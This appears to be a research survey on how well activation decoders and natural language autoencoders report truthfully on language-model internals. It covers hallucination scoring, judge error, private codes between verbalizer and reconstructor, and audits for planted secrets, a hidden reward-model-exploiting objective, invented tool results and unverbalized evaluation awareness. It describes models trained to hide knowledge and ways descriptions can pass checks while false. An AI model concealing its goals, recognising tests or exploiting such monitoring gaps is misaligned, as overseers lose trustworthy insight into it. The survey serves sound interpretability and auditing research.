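| Inverter before preference training | 0% | 6% |
| Inverter after preference training | 3% | 10% |

The question presupposes a name, which may explain why the verbalizers that were given it nearly always supplied one. But the inverter, which was not given the question, also had a different training objective, and that could also account for the difference. A cleaner test would give one decoder the same activations with and without the question and count the names it invents in each case.

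### False answers and empty answers

The inverter rarely makes things up, but it also hardly ever gives a name. A decoder can avoid false statements entirely by saying nothing informative.

Empty answers are common. The activation oracle that was tested on incomplete word problems also gave 77 answers about 33 pieces of reasoning on geometry, physics, logic and other subjects. Claude Opus, acting as judge, classed 38 of them (49.4 percent) as vague or generic. With only 77 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38 to 61 percent. Specific answers could also be wrong. When the model was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in BANANA, again the right theme with the wrong detail.

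Making a decoder less vague can make it hallucinate more. When Bauer and colleagues switched to training questions that required more specific answers, the hallucination score on AObench at first got worse. They think this happened because a specific claim can be wrong in ways a vague one can't. Apart from that first step, they report that the score rose steadily from 68.8 to 84.6 percent, where higher is better. Specificity, adjusted for chance, rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so the oracles improved on both measures but were still mostly vague.

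The hallucination score averages a test for obviously wrong statements with tests of whether the oracle can identify the subject of a problem, detect missing information and name the numbers in an equation. An oracle could therefore raise its score by getting better at naming numbers while making up just as much about a model's reasoning.

Bazzani and Mossing found that rewarding factual claims throughout training made descriptions vague and hedged.

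A score therefore has to count both faults. If a decoder gives $c$ correct, $f$ false and $e$ empty answers, a simple rule is

$$\text{score} = \frac{c - \lambda f}{c + f + e}$$

where $\lambda$ is the cost of a false answer relative to the benefit of a correct one. Suppose one decoder gives 40 correct and 60 false answers to 100 questions, while another gives 8 correct, 2 false and 90 empty ones. The cautious decoder is right in 80 percent of its claims and the talkative one in 40 percent. If a false lead costs as much as a true one is worth ($\lambda = 1$), the cautious decoder wins by 0.06 to −0.20. If false leads are cheap to check ($\lambda = 0.25$), the talkative decoder wins by 0.25 to 0.075. An auditor looking for ideas to test by other methods might well prefer the talkative one.

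The rule also determines when a decoder should guess. A guess with probability $p$ of being right raises the expected score only if $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A benchmark that scores both false and empty answers as zero has $\lambda = 0$, so any guess that could be right raises the expected score.

### Repetition and agreement

Readers can spot some false claims by checking whether they recur across descriptions of nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the autoencoder describe each of the last ten tokens of a text, then counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated each claim it made about the final token. Claims that recurred were more often true. Neighbouring activations share much of their content, so a real feature of the text tends to appear in several descriptions, while random inventions vary between them.

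But an auditor who ignored every claim that appeared only once would miss some true ones. Bazzani and Mossing found that when a model had a secret word, descriptions of its activations mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. Repetition is a better guide to facts that matter throughout a passage than to states that last only a token or two.

An auditor can also filter out false statements by asking a decoder about the same activation several times and checking whether its answers agree. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers from an oracle about each activation and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. In their test with secret words, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. The filter kept answers for 19.4 percent of the items, and 94.3 percent of those answers were right. Of every 100 items, about 18 were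 left with a correct answer and one with a false answer. The filter removed nearly all the errors, but also about three fifths of the correct answers. It needs no further training, and the auditor can choose a stricter or looser threshold.

Agreement measures how consistently a decoder gives an answer, which is a different thing from whether the answer is true. If the decoder gives a particular answer with probability $p$ each time, the chance that at least eight of ten samples agree on it is

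$$\sum_{j=8}^{10} \binom{10}{j}\, p^{\,j}\,(1-p)^{10-j}$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is about 5 percent, and at $p = 0.95$ it is about 99 percent, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the prior makes the decoder give the same false answer nearly every time, that answer will pass the filter, and taking more samples will not reveal the error. The filter is better suited to secret words, because there are many possible wrong words and the errors can differ between samples. Oracles that tend to answer "No" to everything would easily reach consensus on a yes-or-no question, even when the correct answer is "Yes".

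Agreement between different decoders is also weak evidence if they share a prior. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, one patient summary described a 17-year-old with chest pain and mentioned no medication. When asked for a medication, symptom or other finding, all three question-answering verbalizers mentioned warfarin, a blood thinner, each with a different background (a mechanical heart valve, a recent fall and a blood clot). The researchers had trained all three on the same questions and answers, so their agreement was little evidence that the drug was in the text.

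An auditor can test the decoder on null activations, such as a random vector or the activation for an unrelated patient. If the decoder still consistently answers "warfarin", the auditor should disregard that answer, however often it recurs.

### Training decoders to invent less

One of the simplest remedies is to increase the activation's influence on the oracle. Bauer and colleagues doubled the length of the vector that Karvonen and colleagues' formula adds to the oracle's own activation. The hallucination score improved from 79 to 85 percent, but the average over the whole benchmark improved only slightly. They suggest that language models usually spread their attention over many tokens and rarely depend on one, so a vector inserted at the usual length has too little influence.

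*Faithful Activation Verbalization* uses preference training instead. The inverter writes eight versions of the text behind an activation, and each version receives the reward

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

Here $G$ measures how well another model can answer a question about the gist of the original text using only the inverter's version, and $D$ measures the same for a question about a detail. $A$ measures the overlap in proper nouns and numbers. If the original contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024" and the inverter writes "Alice" and "London", the two share one item, so $A = 2 \times 1/(3+2) = 0.4$. Training then makes the version with the highest reward more likely relative to the one with the lowest.

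This recovered much more information. For a four-billion-parameter inverter reading Llama activations, the gist score rose from 0.346 to 0.625 and the detail score from 0.433 to 0.623. The best competing verbalizer scored 0.454 on gist and 0.531 on detail. Training only on the winning versions, without contrasting them with the losing ones, helped very little.

The evidence that preference training reduced hallucination is weaker. The inverter invented names in 6 percent of the patient summaries before preference training and in 10 percent after it, so its advantage over the other verbalizers on this test must come from its design or earlier training. Preference training also lowered its accuracy on patients' sex from 96 to 70 percent, the same score as a model given no information about the patient. Its outputs became longer and more repetitive.

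The reward may explain the extra names. For $G$ and $D$, a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero, and the instructions require the answering model always to give its best guess. This is the case $\lambda = 0$, in which any chance of being right makes guessing better than admitting ignorance. Only $A$ penalises an invented name, and it has less than a third of the weight.

A more direct approach is to reward statements that match the input text. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about one 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, describes an autoencoder that produced explanations in which about 90 percent of names, numbers and quotations had no support in the input. The researcher added a reward for the share of these items that appear word for word in the input. Over 800 training steps, that share rose from 12 to 42 percent, while reconstruction quality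 stayed about the same.

The result shows that an autoencoder doesn't need so many false names to reconstruct activations well. But the reward and the reported measure are the same string match, and a decoder can score well on it by copying the input. The string match would even penalise the most valuable statements. If a model has learned that Alice Harlow is Norwegian and the text doesn't mention Norway, a description that correctly names the country gets no credit.

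Lek and colleagues change the reconstruction task instead of checking descriptions against the text. A description then has to help identify the whole range of activations it could refer to, rather than a single best guess. In their experiments on three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth of unsupported claims.

### Errors by the judge

Nearly all of these figures depend on a language model's classification of claims as true or false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Haiku sometimes miscategorizes claims, and Denamganaï notes that the experiment with false warm starts didn't test whether a language model can validly judge plausibility.

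If a judge accepts a share $a$ of true claims and a share $b$ of false ones, and the real share of true claims is $p$, the measured share is

$$m = a\,p + b\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{m-b}{a-b}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones. If it accepted 64 percent of the claims about themes, 67.5 percent of them would actually be true, a small correction. If it accepted 24 percent of the claims about details, only 17.5 percent of them would be true. Wrongly accepted claims inflate the measured rate most when nearly all the claims are false.

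The experiment with false warm starts partly checks this. Before the round-trip training, the judge accepted only 0.08 percent of the deliberately false autoencoder's claims, so it must rarely accept plain falsehoods. It could still be too strict. If it accepted only half of the true claims, about 15 percent of the normal autoencoder's claims would be true, rather than 7.6 percent. It might also accept false claims more readily when they are close to the truth. For instance, if a text cites the Joseon annals by their English title, one judge might accept the Korean title and another might reject it. A judge that accepts broad claims more readily than precise ones would also exaggerate the gap between themes and details.

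In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, three strong models ranked 2,000 answers similarly, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.88, but this is limited evidence that the rankings are right, because similar models can make the same mistakes. Bauer and colleagues couldn't get a language model to label oracle answers reliably as good or bad, even with explicit criteria. When they trained oracles on such judgements, some scores improved and others fell. A judge's errors do more damage when it is used for training, because the decoder is rewarded for any false statement the judge accepts.

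Grading a sample by hand gives estimates of $a$ and $b$. Two of Anthropic's researchers graded 186 descriptions on another measure, whether the description shows that the model suspects a test, and agreed with the automated grader on 97 percent. That agreement is good but may not be enough for rare findings. If one description in 100 shows suspicion and the grader wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest, about three quarters of the descriptions it flags will be false positives.

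## Does rebuilding the activation from the text show that the text is true?

A natural language autoencoder can be scored without a judge, by how well it reconstructs the activation from the text. This score is available even for descriptions of a model's reasoning, which a judge can't check against the input text. If better reconstructions reliably indicated more accurate descriptions, the score would solve most of the problems with validating decoders.

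### The case for the round trip

A good reconstruction score shows that the text carries information about the activation, because the reconstructor receives only the text. Denamganaï used the reconstructor of a released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder to match descriptions of 40 conversations to their activations. The matches were correct 95 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing.

The activation can also be rebuilt more accurately from descriptions than from the input text. Dingeto tested a released autoencoder for the same model on web text, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction. The descriptions scored 0.84, while the input text scored 0.27. The gap is partly because the reconstructor was trained on descriptions rather than ordinary prose, but Dingeto thinks most of it has another cause.

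Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see another advantage for audits. A deceptive model might lie if asked whether it suspected a test, but a verbalizer might still report the suspicion because it is rewarded for encoding the activation as fully as possible. They acknowledge, however, that the training objective doesn't require the text to be true.

### Swapping the words

It is easy to see why the objective can't enforce truth. Suppose a verbalizer writes "Norway" wherever "Sweden" would be correct, and the reverse, and the reconstructor reads the two words with the same swap. If $\sigma$ is the swap and $z$ the original description, the new verbalizer writes $\sigma(z)$ and the new reconstructor is $AR'(y) = AR(\sigma^{-1}(y))$. Then

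$$AR'(\sigma(z)) = AR(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))) = AR(z)$$

Every reconstruction and every score stays the same, but the statements about the two countries that were correct are now false. The two models could swap "wants to help the user" and "wants to deceive the user" in the same way. Only the warm start and the penalty for drifting from it keep the words close to their usual meanings.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* gave one autoencoder a warm start of deliberately false guesses. After round-trip training, it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one, although almost none of its claims were true. Before that training, their scores were 0.33 and 0.61 respectively.

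The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough for a good score. An autoencoder trained only on the last paragraph of each guess, which describes the final token, reached 0.67. The other is that the false claims may vary with the text in a pattern the reconstructor can learn. In either case, a high score for a whole description is little reason to believe a particular sentence in it.

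Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the point with a philosophical distinction between the part of a description that identifies an activation and the part that characterizes what the activation does. Suppose a description mentions that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The vocabulary may be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the reconstruction score.

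Even a true description can identify an activation without explaining it. In their example, a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first gives any idea of how the model got there. If both phrases led to the same reconstruction, the score couldn't be higher for the more explanatory one. They make the same point in reply to the hope that verbalizers will be honest, since a complete encoding would identify the activation perfectly but could still be wrong about what the activation does.

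Šekrst and Geld accept that statements about motives can affect the score. If two motives produce different activations, an autoencoder can score better by describing them differently. But the swap shows that the score doesn't depend on which description goes with which motive.

The score can also ignore true statements. Lek and colleagues show that when activations and reconstructions both have length one, the lowest average error a reconstructor can reach for a description $z$ is

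$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the mean of all the activations that $z$ might describe. Imagine four equally likely activations pointing north, south, east and west. Their mean is zero, so the lowest possible error is 2. A description that correctly narrows the choice to east or west rules out half the possibilities, but the mean of those two is also zero, so the error stays at 2 and the verbalizer gets no credit.

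Lek and colleagues propose an alternative, Flow-NLA, which gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy lies between north and east, a description that says "east or west" is enough to identify east. On Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 77.8 percent to 60.8 percent. Lek and colleagues caution that the new reward can still favour unsupported statements, since it too measures how well the text predicts the activation.

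### Flipping one claim at a time

A score for a whole description can hide which claims contribute to it. Dingeto therefore changes one claim at a time and measures how much the reconstruction suffers. Let $f$ be the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and activations that don't belong together. The score of a description $z$ of activation $h$ is

$$\tilde r(z) = \frac{\cos(AR(z),\,h) - f}{1 - f}$$

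and the grounding of a claim $c$ is the drop in that score when the claim alone is flipped to a false or different alternative, giving the text $z_{\neg c}$:

$$\Delta(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold, such as 0.05.

Here is an example from Dingeto's experiments with invented stories. A small model reads about Mia, who is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer describes a story about Mia at the market with a mirror, who goes on to paint and finds a shell. This description scores 0.94. Flipping its details one by one gives these results:

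| Detail | True of the story? | Score after the flip | Drop | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.93 | 0.01 | No |
| Market | No, forest | 0.84 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Mirror | No, compass | 0.83 | 0.11 | Yes |
| Paint | No, juggle | 0.80 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Shell | No, bead | 0.94 | 0.00 | No |

The only true detail is ungrounded, and all three grounded details are false. Grounding therefore measures whether the reconstructor uses a claim, not whether the claim is true.

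Dingeto applied the test to the released Qwen autoencoder, whose descriptions scored 0.84, and found that only 2.1 percent of 1,517 specific claims (about 32) were grounded. The share rose to 4.2 percent at a threshold of 0.02 and fell to 1.6 percent at 0.10. Random variation can't explain the low figure, because 95 percent of flips that should have had no effect changed the score by less than 0.017.

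One language model that Dingeto tried for writing the edits changed the intended claim and nothing else in 68 percent of cases. It often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. The final audit used a model whose edits were valid 99 percent of the time.

The 2 percent is a lower bound because the reconstruction score can miss information that the activation contains. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, the score detected the topic only 28 percent of the time. If flips failed to detect grounded claims at the same rate, the true share of grounded claims would be about 7.5 percent. It could be higher, since a reconstructor may be less sensitive to details than to topics. Repetition could also hide some grounding, because if a description mentions Korea in four places, changing one mention leaves the other three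 intact.

Most of the missing details probably weren't in the activation in a form that a reconstructor could use. After correction for chance, linear probes recovered specific facts with about 6 percent accuracy and the general subject with 18 percent. This fits the earlier finding that text recovered from a single activation keeps the topic but loses the names. The reconstruction score barely penalises the verbalizer for making up the missing details.

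Dingeto tried two ways of directly rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, meaning claims that the reconstructor depends on. The reward rose, but the share of grounded claims didn't change, because the verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences so that each unit scored higher.

### Wording that only the partner understands

The invented stories reveal a different failure. Dingeto built them from templates, so no judge is needed to determine whether a detail is true. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed what Dingeto calls private codes, false wording that the reconstruction depends on. "Market" in the story about Mia is an example. The pair might have come to use it for forests, for instance. One of the grounded details, painting, refers to an event that the model hadn't yet read about when Dingeto recorded the activation,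 so the word must have been conveying something else.

To expose the codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never trained on this verbalizer's output. For details that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop didn't happen simply because the new reconstructor was worse overall.

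Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden encoding in the Claude autoencoders by rewriting the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training. Summarizing them or removing their contradictions reduced FVE more, but those changes also remove information. The researchers found little evidence of a hidden code, though they think one would probably emerge with enough optimization.

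Dingeto got a similar result with the released Qwen autoencoder:

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Synonyms for some words | 0.70 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

Denamganaï had another model paraphrase descriptions of 60 conversations. The median paraphrase moved the reconstruction by 2.1 percent of the distance to another conversation's description, while shuffling the words moved it by 15.2 percent. But one paraphrase in twenty moved it by more than 25 percent, and nothing in the text showed which ones would.

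These tests make it unlikely that the released autoencoders rely on odd spellings or particular synonyms, but they can't rule out codes like the one in the story about Mia. A French translation of "at the market" places her at the market too, so a reconstructor that treats markets as forests would rebuild the activation just as well from the translation. Detecting such a code requires the true facts or an independent reconstructor.

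Denamganaï cites a test in which Audrey Anurin gave one released model's descriptions to another model's reconstructor. The reconstructor recovered much of the information, but the loss was equivalent to undoing roughly 20 to 60 percent of the improvement from round-trip training. That loss could come partly from private conventions and partly from differences between the models.

### Right conversation, wrong claim

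Denamganaï's main experiment compares two easily confused tasks. Identification means telling which activation a description belongs to. Discrimination means telling a true description of an activation from a false description of it, which is what an auditor needs to do. Denamganaï expected autoencoders to be good at identification and poor at discrimination, because training scores each reconstruction against a single activation and never presents a false alternative.

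The reconstructor stood in for a human reader, and the description whose reconstruction was closest to the real activation won. This test should favour the autoencoder, because the reconstructor has learned all the patterns in its partner's descriptions and the comparison uses the real activation, which a human reader never sees. The original description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, as reported earlier. Denamganaï then had a language model write rival descriptions that each changed a single claim, for instance from trademark compliance to copyright compliance. The original won only 60.2 percent of the comparisons with these rivals, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. The 95 percent interval, 47 to 73 percent, includes chance.

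The angles between the vectors show why. The reconstructions already miss the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves a reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, but mostly sideways relative to the target, so the error barely grows. On average, a rival description with one false claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. The score therefore penalised rewording a true description more than making one of its claims false.

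The experiment has a weakness that could make discrimination look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true, but other researchers found that the text supported only a small share of the claims by released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoders. If the original claim was already false, the comparison is between two falsehoods, and even a perfect test has no reason to prefer the first. Suppose a share $p$ of the altered claims were true, the reconstructor ranked those correctly with probability $q$, and the rest were a coin toss. The expected result is

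$$\tfrac{1}{2} + p\,\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $p = 0.3$, a reconstructor that was right about true claims 84 percent of the time would produce the observed 60.2 percent. Repeating the experiment with only claims that the conversation confirms would show whether the reconstructor is that accurate.

A result slightly above chance does suggest a weak signal. When Denamganaï swapped single words mechanically, without ensuring that the meaning changed, the original text gave the better reconstruction between 48 and 51 percent of the time, so the reconstructor isn't just responding to the decoder's exact words. But all the alternative texts concerned facts about the conversation, so the experiment doesn't test claims about what the model was thinking.

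### Why deleting a claim gives a different answer

The best evidence that reconstruction can indicate truth comes from deleting claims instead of changing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions by the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder and found that removing true claims worsened reconstruction more than removing false ones. Among false claims, removing those related to the input text worsened it more than removing unrelated ones.

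This is compatible with the audits, because deleting a claim can remove information about the topic that flipping the claim keeps. For example, deleting the name of the Korean king Jungjong from a description removes a clue that the text is about Korean history. Replacing it with Sejong, another Korean king, makes the claim false but keeps the clue. If a reconstructor used only the topic, its output would change after the deletion but not after the flip. The two results also come from different autoencoders, and the larger Claude model may keep more detail in its activations.

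Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletions similarly. They argue that if the score measured truth, related false claims would contribute no more to it than unrelated ones. The ranking of true, related and unrelated claims is what we would expect if the score measured closeness to the activation's content, since true claims are usually the closest. A related false claim often implies something true, such as that the text is about Korea, and the reconstructor can use that.

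A clear difference in averages can also be almost useless for judging a single claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting a true claim lowers the score by 0.02 on average and deleting a false one lowers it by 0.01, and that both effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. A few thousand claims would clearly establish the difference. But given one true claim and one false one, deleting the true claim would lower the score more only 56 percent of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the reconstructor as only a weak verifier of individual claims. They also deleted only claims about the input text, so their result doesn't show that reconstruction favours true statements about a model's reasoning.

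### Training the model to stay readable

If details are missing from the activation, no improvement to the verbalizer can recover them. Dingeto therefore proposes changing the target model. The method, RECAP, attaches simple linear predictors to one of the model's layers during training. They have to predict chosen facts from the activation, such as which words occurred in the recent text, and the model trains to make this possible:

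$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text, and $w$ sets how much the predictors matter. Because the facts come from outside the model, the model and its predictors can't satisfy the objective by sharing a false convention. Dingeto also measures success with new probes instead of the predictors used in training.

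RECAP worked almost perfectly with the invented stories. Text from new autoencoders trained on the changed models gave the chosen details correctly nearly every time, and the private codes disappeared in all five runs. RECAP also raised the language loss by 0.001 nats, which corresponds to an increase of about 0.1 percent in perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token.

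Results on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, were more mixed. For 64 chosen words, new probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The language loss rose by 0.010 nats, or about 1 percent in perplexity, which Dingeto couldn't distinguish from zero. For 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or 15 to 22 percent in perplexity. RECAP raised the share of the verbalizer's statements about the chosen words that were true from 6 to 44 percent, so more than half were still false.

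The probes are therefore more reliable, and they are also better at detecting deliberate deception. Dingeto simulated an adversary that replaces a true word in a description with whichever false word worsens the reconstruction score least. Choosing the word this way removed about 87 percent of the reconstruction penalty for a random lie. A probe on the RECAP model still distinguished the lies from true statements with an AUROC of 0.95, but a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

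The training has to continue as long as the model keeps learning. When Dingeto fine-tuned the model without the predictors, the AUROC for the chosen words fell from above 0.98 to about 0.84 within 250 steps. Applying the extra loss at every tenth step preserved much of the benefit. RECAP can't make a model readable without further training, and it gave no advantage for words outside the chosen set.

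It also guarantees only that the activation contains a fact, which the model may not use. In one of Dingeto's tests, patching the activation that held the chosen content barely changed the model's behaviour. Auditors have a harder problem finding labels, because nobody has labels for whether an ordinary model intended to deceive that are comparable to those used to train a predictor of whether a word occurred in a text, which anyone can check.

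## How can a statement be tested when the truth about the model is hidden?

Nobody can look up what a model believes or intends, and asking the model doesn't settle the question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after an interaction, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5 percent of evaluations and its successor, Opus 4.6, recognised 45.5 percent. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated unprompted only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. Someone who read only the transcripts would have thought Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations less often than the older model.

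A decoder could report a suspicion that the model has but doesn't write down, or it could make one up. Researchers have to distinguish these cases indirectly. They can plant a fact in a model and check whether the decoder finds it, or change the circumstances so that a belief should change and check whether the description changes too. They can also steer the model with an edited description, or compare descriptions with the results of other methods.

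### Planting a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they know it. The first gives hints about a secret word that appears in neither its prompts nor its training data. The second answers personal questions as if the user were a woman or, in another version, a man. The third follows an instruction written in its prompt in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits.

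Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on these models. In the word game, they prompted the model to reveal its secret word and asked the oracle to name the word from the model's activations. The oracle was right 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On the encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59 percent and the best earlier method 52 percent.

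The oracle had trained only on the original model, so it couldn't have learned the secret words in training. Always guessing the same one of the 20 words would be right 5 percent of the time, so the oracle's 21 percent is good evidence that it read the words from the activations. Its lead over the earlier method is harder to interpret. That method gave a list of likely words to a separate model with four billion parameters, which then guessed the secret word, while the oracle has nine billion parameters and reads the activations itself. The earlier method might have closed part of the gap with a better guesser.

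The low scores may also be due more to the activations than to the decoders. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse to name its word without retrieving it, which leaves no word in the activations for a decoder to read.

The encoded instructions are a weaker test because the instruction is in the prompt and the original Llama model could already decode some Base64. An oracle built on that model could recover the string and decode it without reading anything the target had worked out. A control by Cywiński and colleagues supports this concern. The same kind of information, extracted from the original models, helped an auditor slightly with the encoded instructions but not with guessing the word or the user's gender.

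Planted secrets can also be unrealistically easy to read. In an earlier version of the experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word-game and gender models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret, and methods that used the models' internals did far better on the word game than they should have. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated data. A secret that a model picked up over a long and varied training process might be even harder to find.

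Decoders do worse when the planted fact is more than a word. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give risky financial advice, give bad medical advice or encourage dangerous sports, then gave an auditing agent the oracle's descriptions of what had changed. The agent averaged about 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the topic without noticing that the advice was bad. Higher grades may not have been possible, since most of these models behaved normally on other subjects. In a similar comparison by Blasi Núñez and colleagues, a simpler method that needs no training beat both oracles and autoencoders on average, though all three beat an agent that could only talk to the models.

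### An audit of a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a more demanding version with a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences, such as one for recipes with chocolate, supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it did so.

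Anthropic reports a test in which an auditing agent could talk to the model and read an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. When agents had no access to the training data, those with an autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, while those without one succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found this described as a known reward-model bias in the autoencoder's output.

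The researchers trained this autoencoder on generic text, but they initialised it from the audited model, as they would in a real audit. The verbalizer's weights therefore contained the invented study before it received any activations. It may have recovered only a recipe with chocolate from the activation and added the study from its own weights. The verbalizers that Torrielli and colleagues applied to secret-word models don't have this problem, because they came from the original models.

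One result suggests that the verbalizer wasn't only reciting what it knew. Autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned specific preferences, such as the one for chocolate, but not reward models. Recall alone shouldn't depend on the layer. Earlier work had also found features for reward-model bias near the middle of this model but not at later layers. A more direct control would be to run the same autoencoder on activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5, which never read about the study, while it writes the same recipe.

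The source may not matter much to an auditor who only wants to uncover the secret, since the verbalizer's knowledge came from the audited model. It does matter if the auditor wants to claim that the model was using the study when it added the chocolate.

Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training often found the invented study almost immediately, and the autoencoder did not help them. It also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents discovered.

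### Setting up cases with a known answer

Researchers can sometimes know the truth without training a secret into a model. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks, such as looking up a licence number, that a broken tool made impossible. They kept the cases where Qwen invented the missing information without admitting it, and checked whether an autoencoder's descriptions indicated an invention. Some did, with phrases such as "mock license records". The false-alarm rate was about 1 percent on transcripts without inventions.

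That low rate is encouraging, but the transcript includes the broken tool, so a verbalizer that recovered the failed lookup could infer that the record was invented even if Qwen's own state didn't represent this. The scores also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use them to compare autoencoders.

Their multiple-choice test with misleading marks also has a known answer. It covers 438 questions where the mark changed Qwen's answer and 438 of matching difficulty where Qwen gave the same wrong answer with or without the mark. None of their improvements to the autoencoder clearly raised the score on this test, and neither did training beyond the first 100 of 500 steps. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

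Other abilities did improve. An autoencoder that received activations from many layers was better at reporting secret words and artificially injected concepts that were easiest to read at early layers. Adding a blend of earlier activations helped with estimating when old prose was written but made little difference elsewhere. Giving the verbalizer 12 consecutive activations instead had the side effect of making it quote longer stretches of the text. Its longest word-for-word quotation averaged 11.2 tokens, up from 2.8, which moved it closer to text inversion.

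Bazzani and Mossing also averaged activations over a window of tokens, so covering long transcripts takes less compute. Wider windows made it harder to recover the secret word, which is easiest to read at the start of the reply, but they made inventions easier to detect until the window was longer than the invented passage.

The reconstruction score kept improving with longer training, but scores for naming a mathematical technique and for dating prose rose early and then fell. The final phase, which rewarded true statements about the text, also made the verbalizer less likely to report injected concepts. This may be because injected concepts don't appear in the text, and the verbalizer had learned to avoid statements the text doesn't support. But an auditor wants such statements when they are true of the model.

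### Predicting how descriptions should change

Researchers usually have no planted answer to check against when they study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed the circumstances in ways that should make Claude Opus 4.6 more or less likely to believe it was in a test. They sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the autoencoder describe the activation at each token. They counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if a grader found it in any of the 50 descriptions.

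This rule is sensitive to false alarms. If each description had an independent 1 percent chance of being a false alarm, about 39 percent of ordinary transcripts ($1 - 0.99^{50}$) would count as aware. Only 2 of 50 transcripts from the coding tool Claude Code (4 percent) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took 4 percent as an approximate noise floor. Anthropic gives a rate below 1 percent for real use of Claude.ai.

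Measured awareness exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test. It reached 16 percent on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The noise floor was estimated from only 50 transcripts and could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so a score just above 5 percent could be noise, while 26 percent is clearly above that range.

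The researchers then steered the model with a vector computed from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control. On all six evaluations, steering towards awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it. But they added the vector at every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads, so the verbalizer may simply have described the added vector, much as an oracle described a model steered with a pirate vector.

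They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. For instance, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within the noise. But rewriting also removed the exam format from the text, so a verbalizer that only recovered the prompt would show the same drop.

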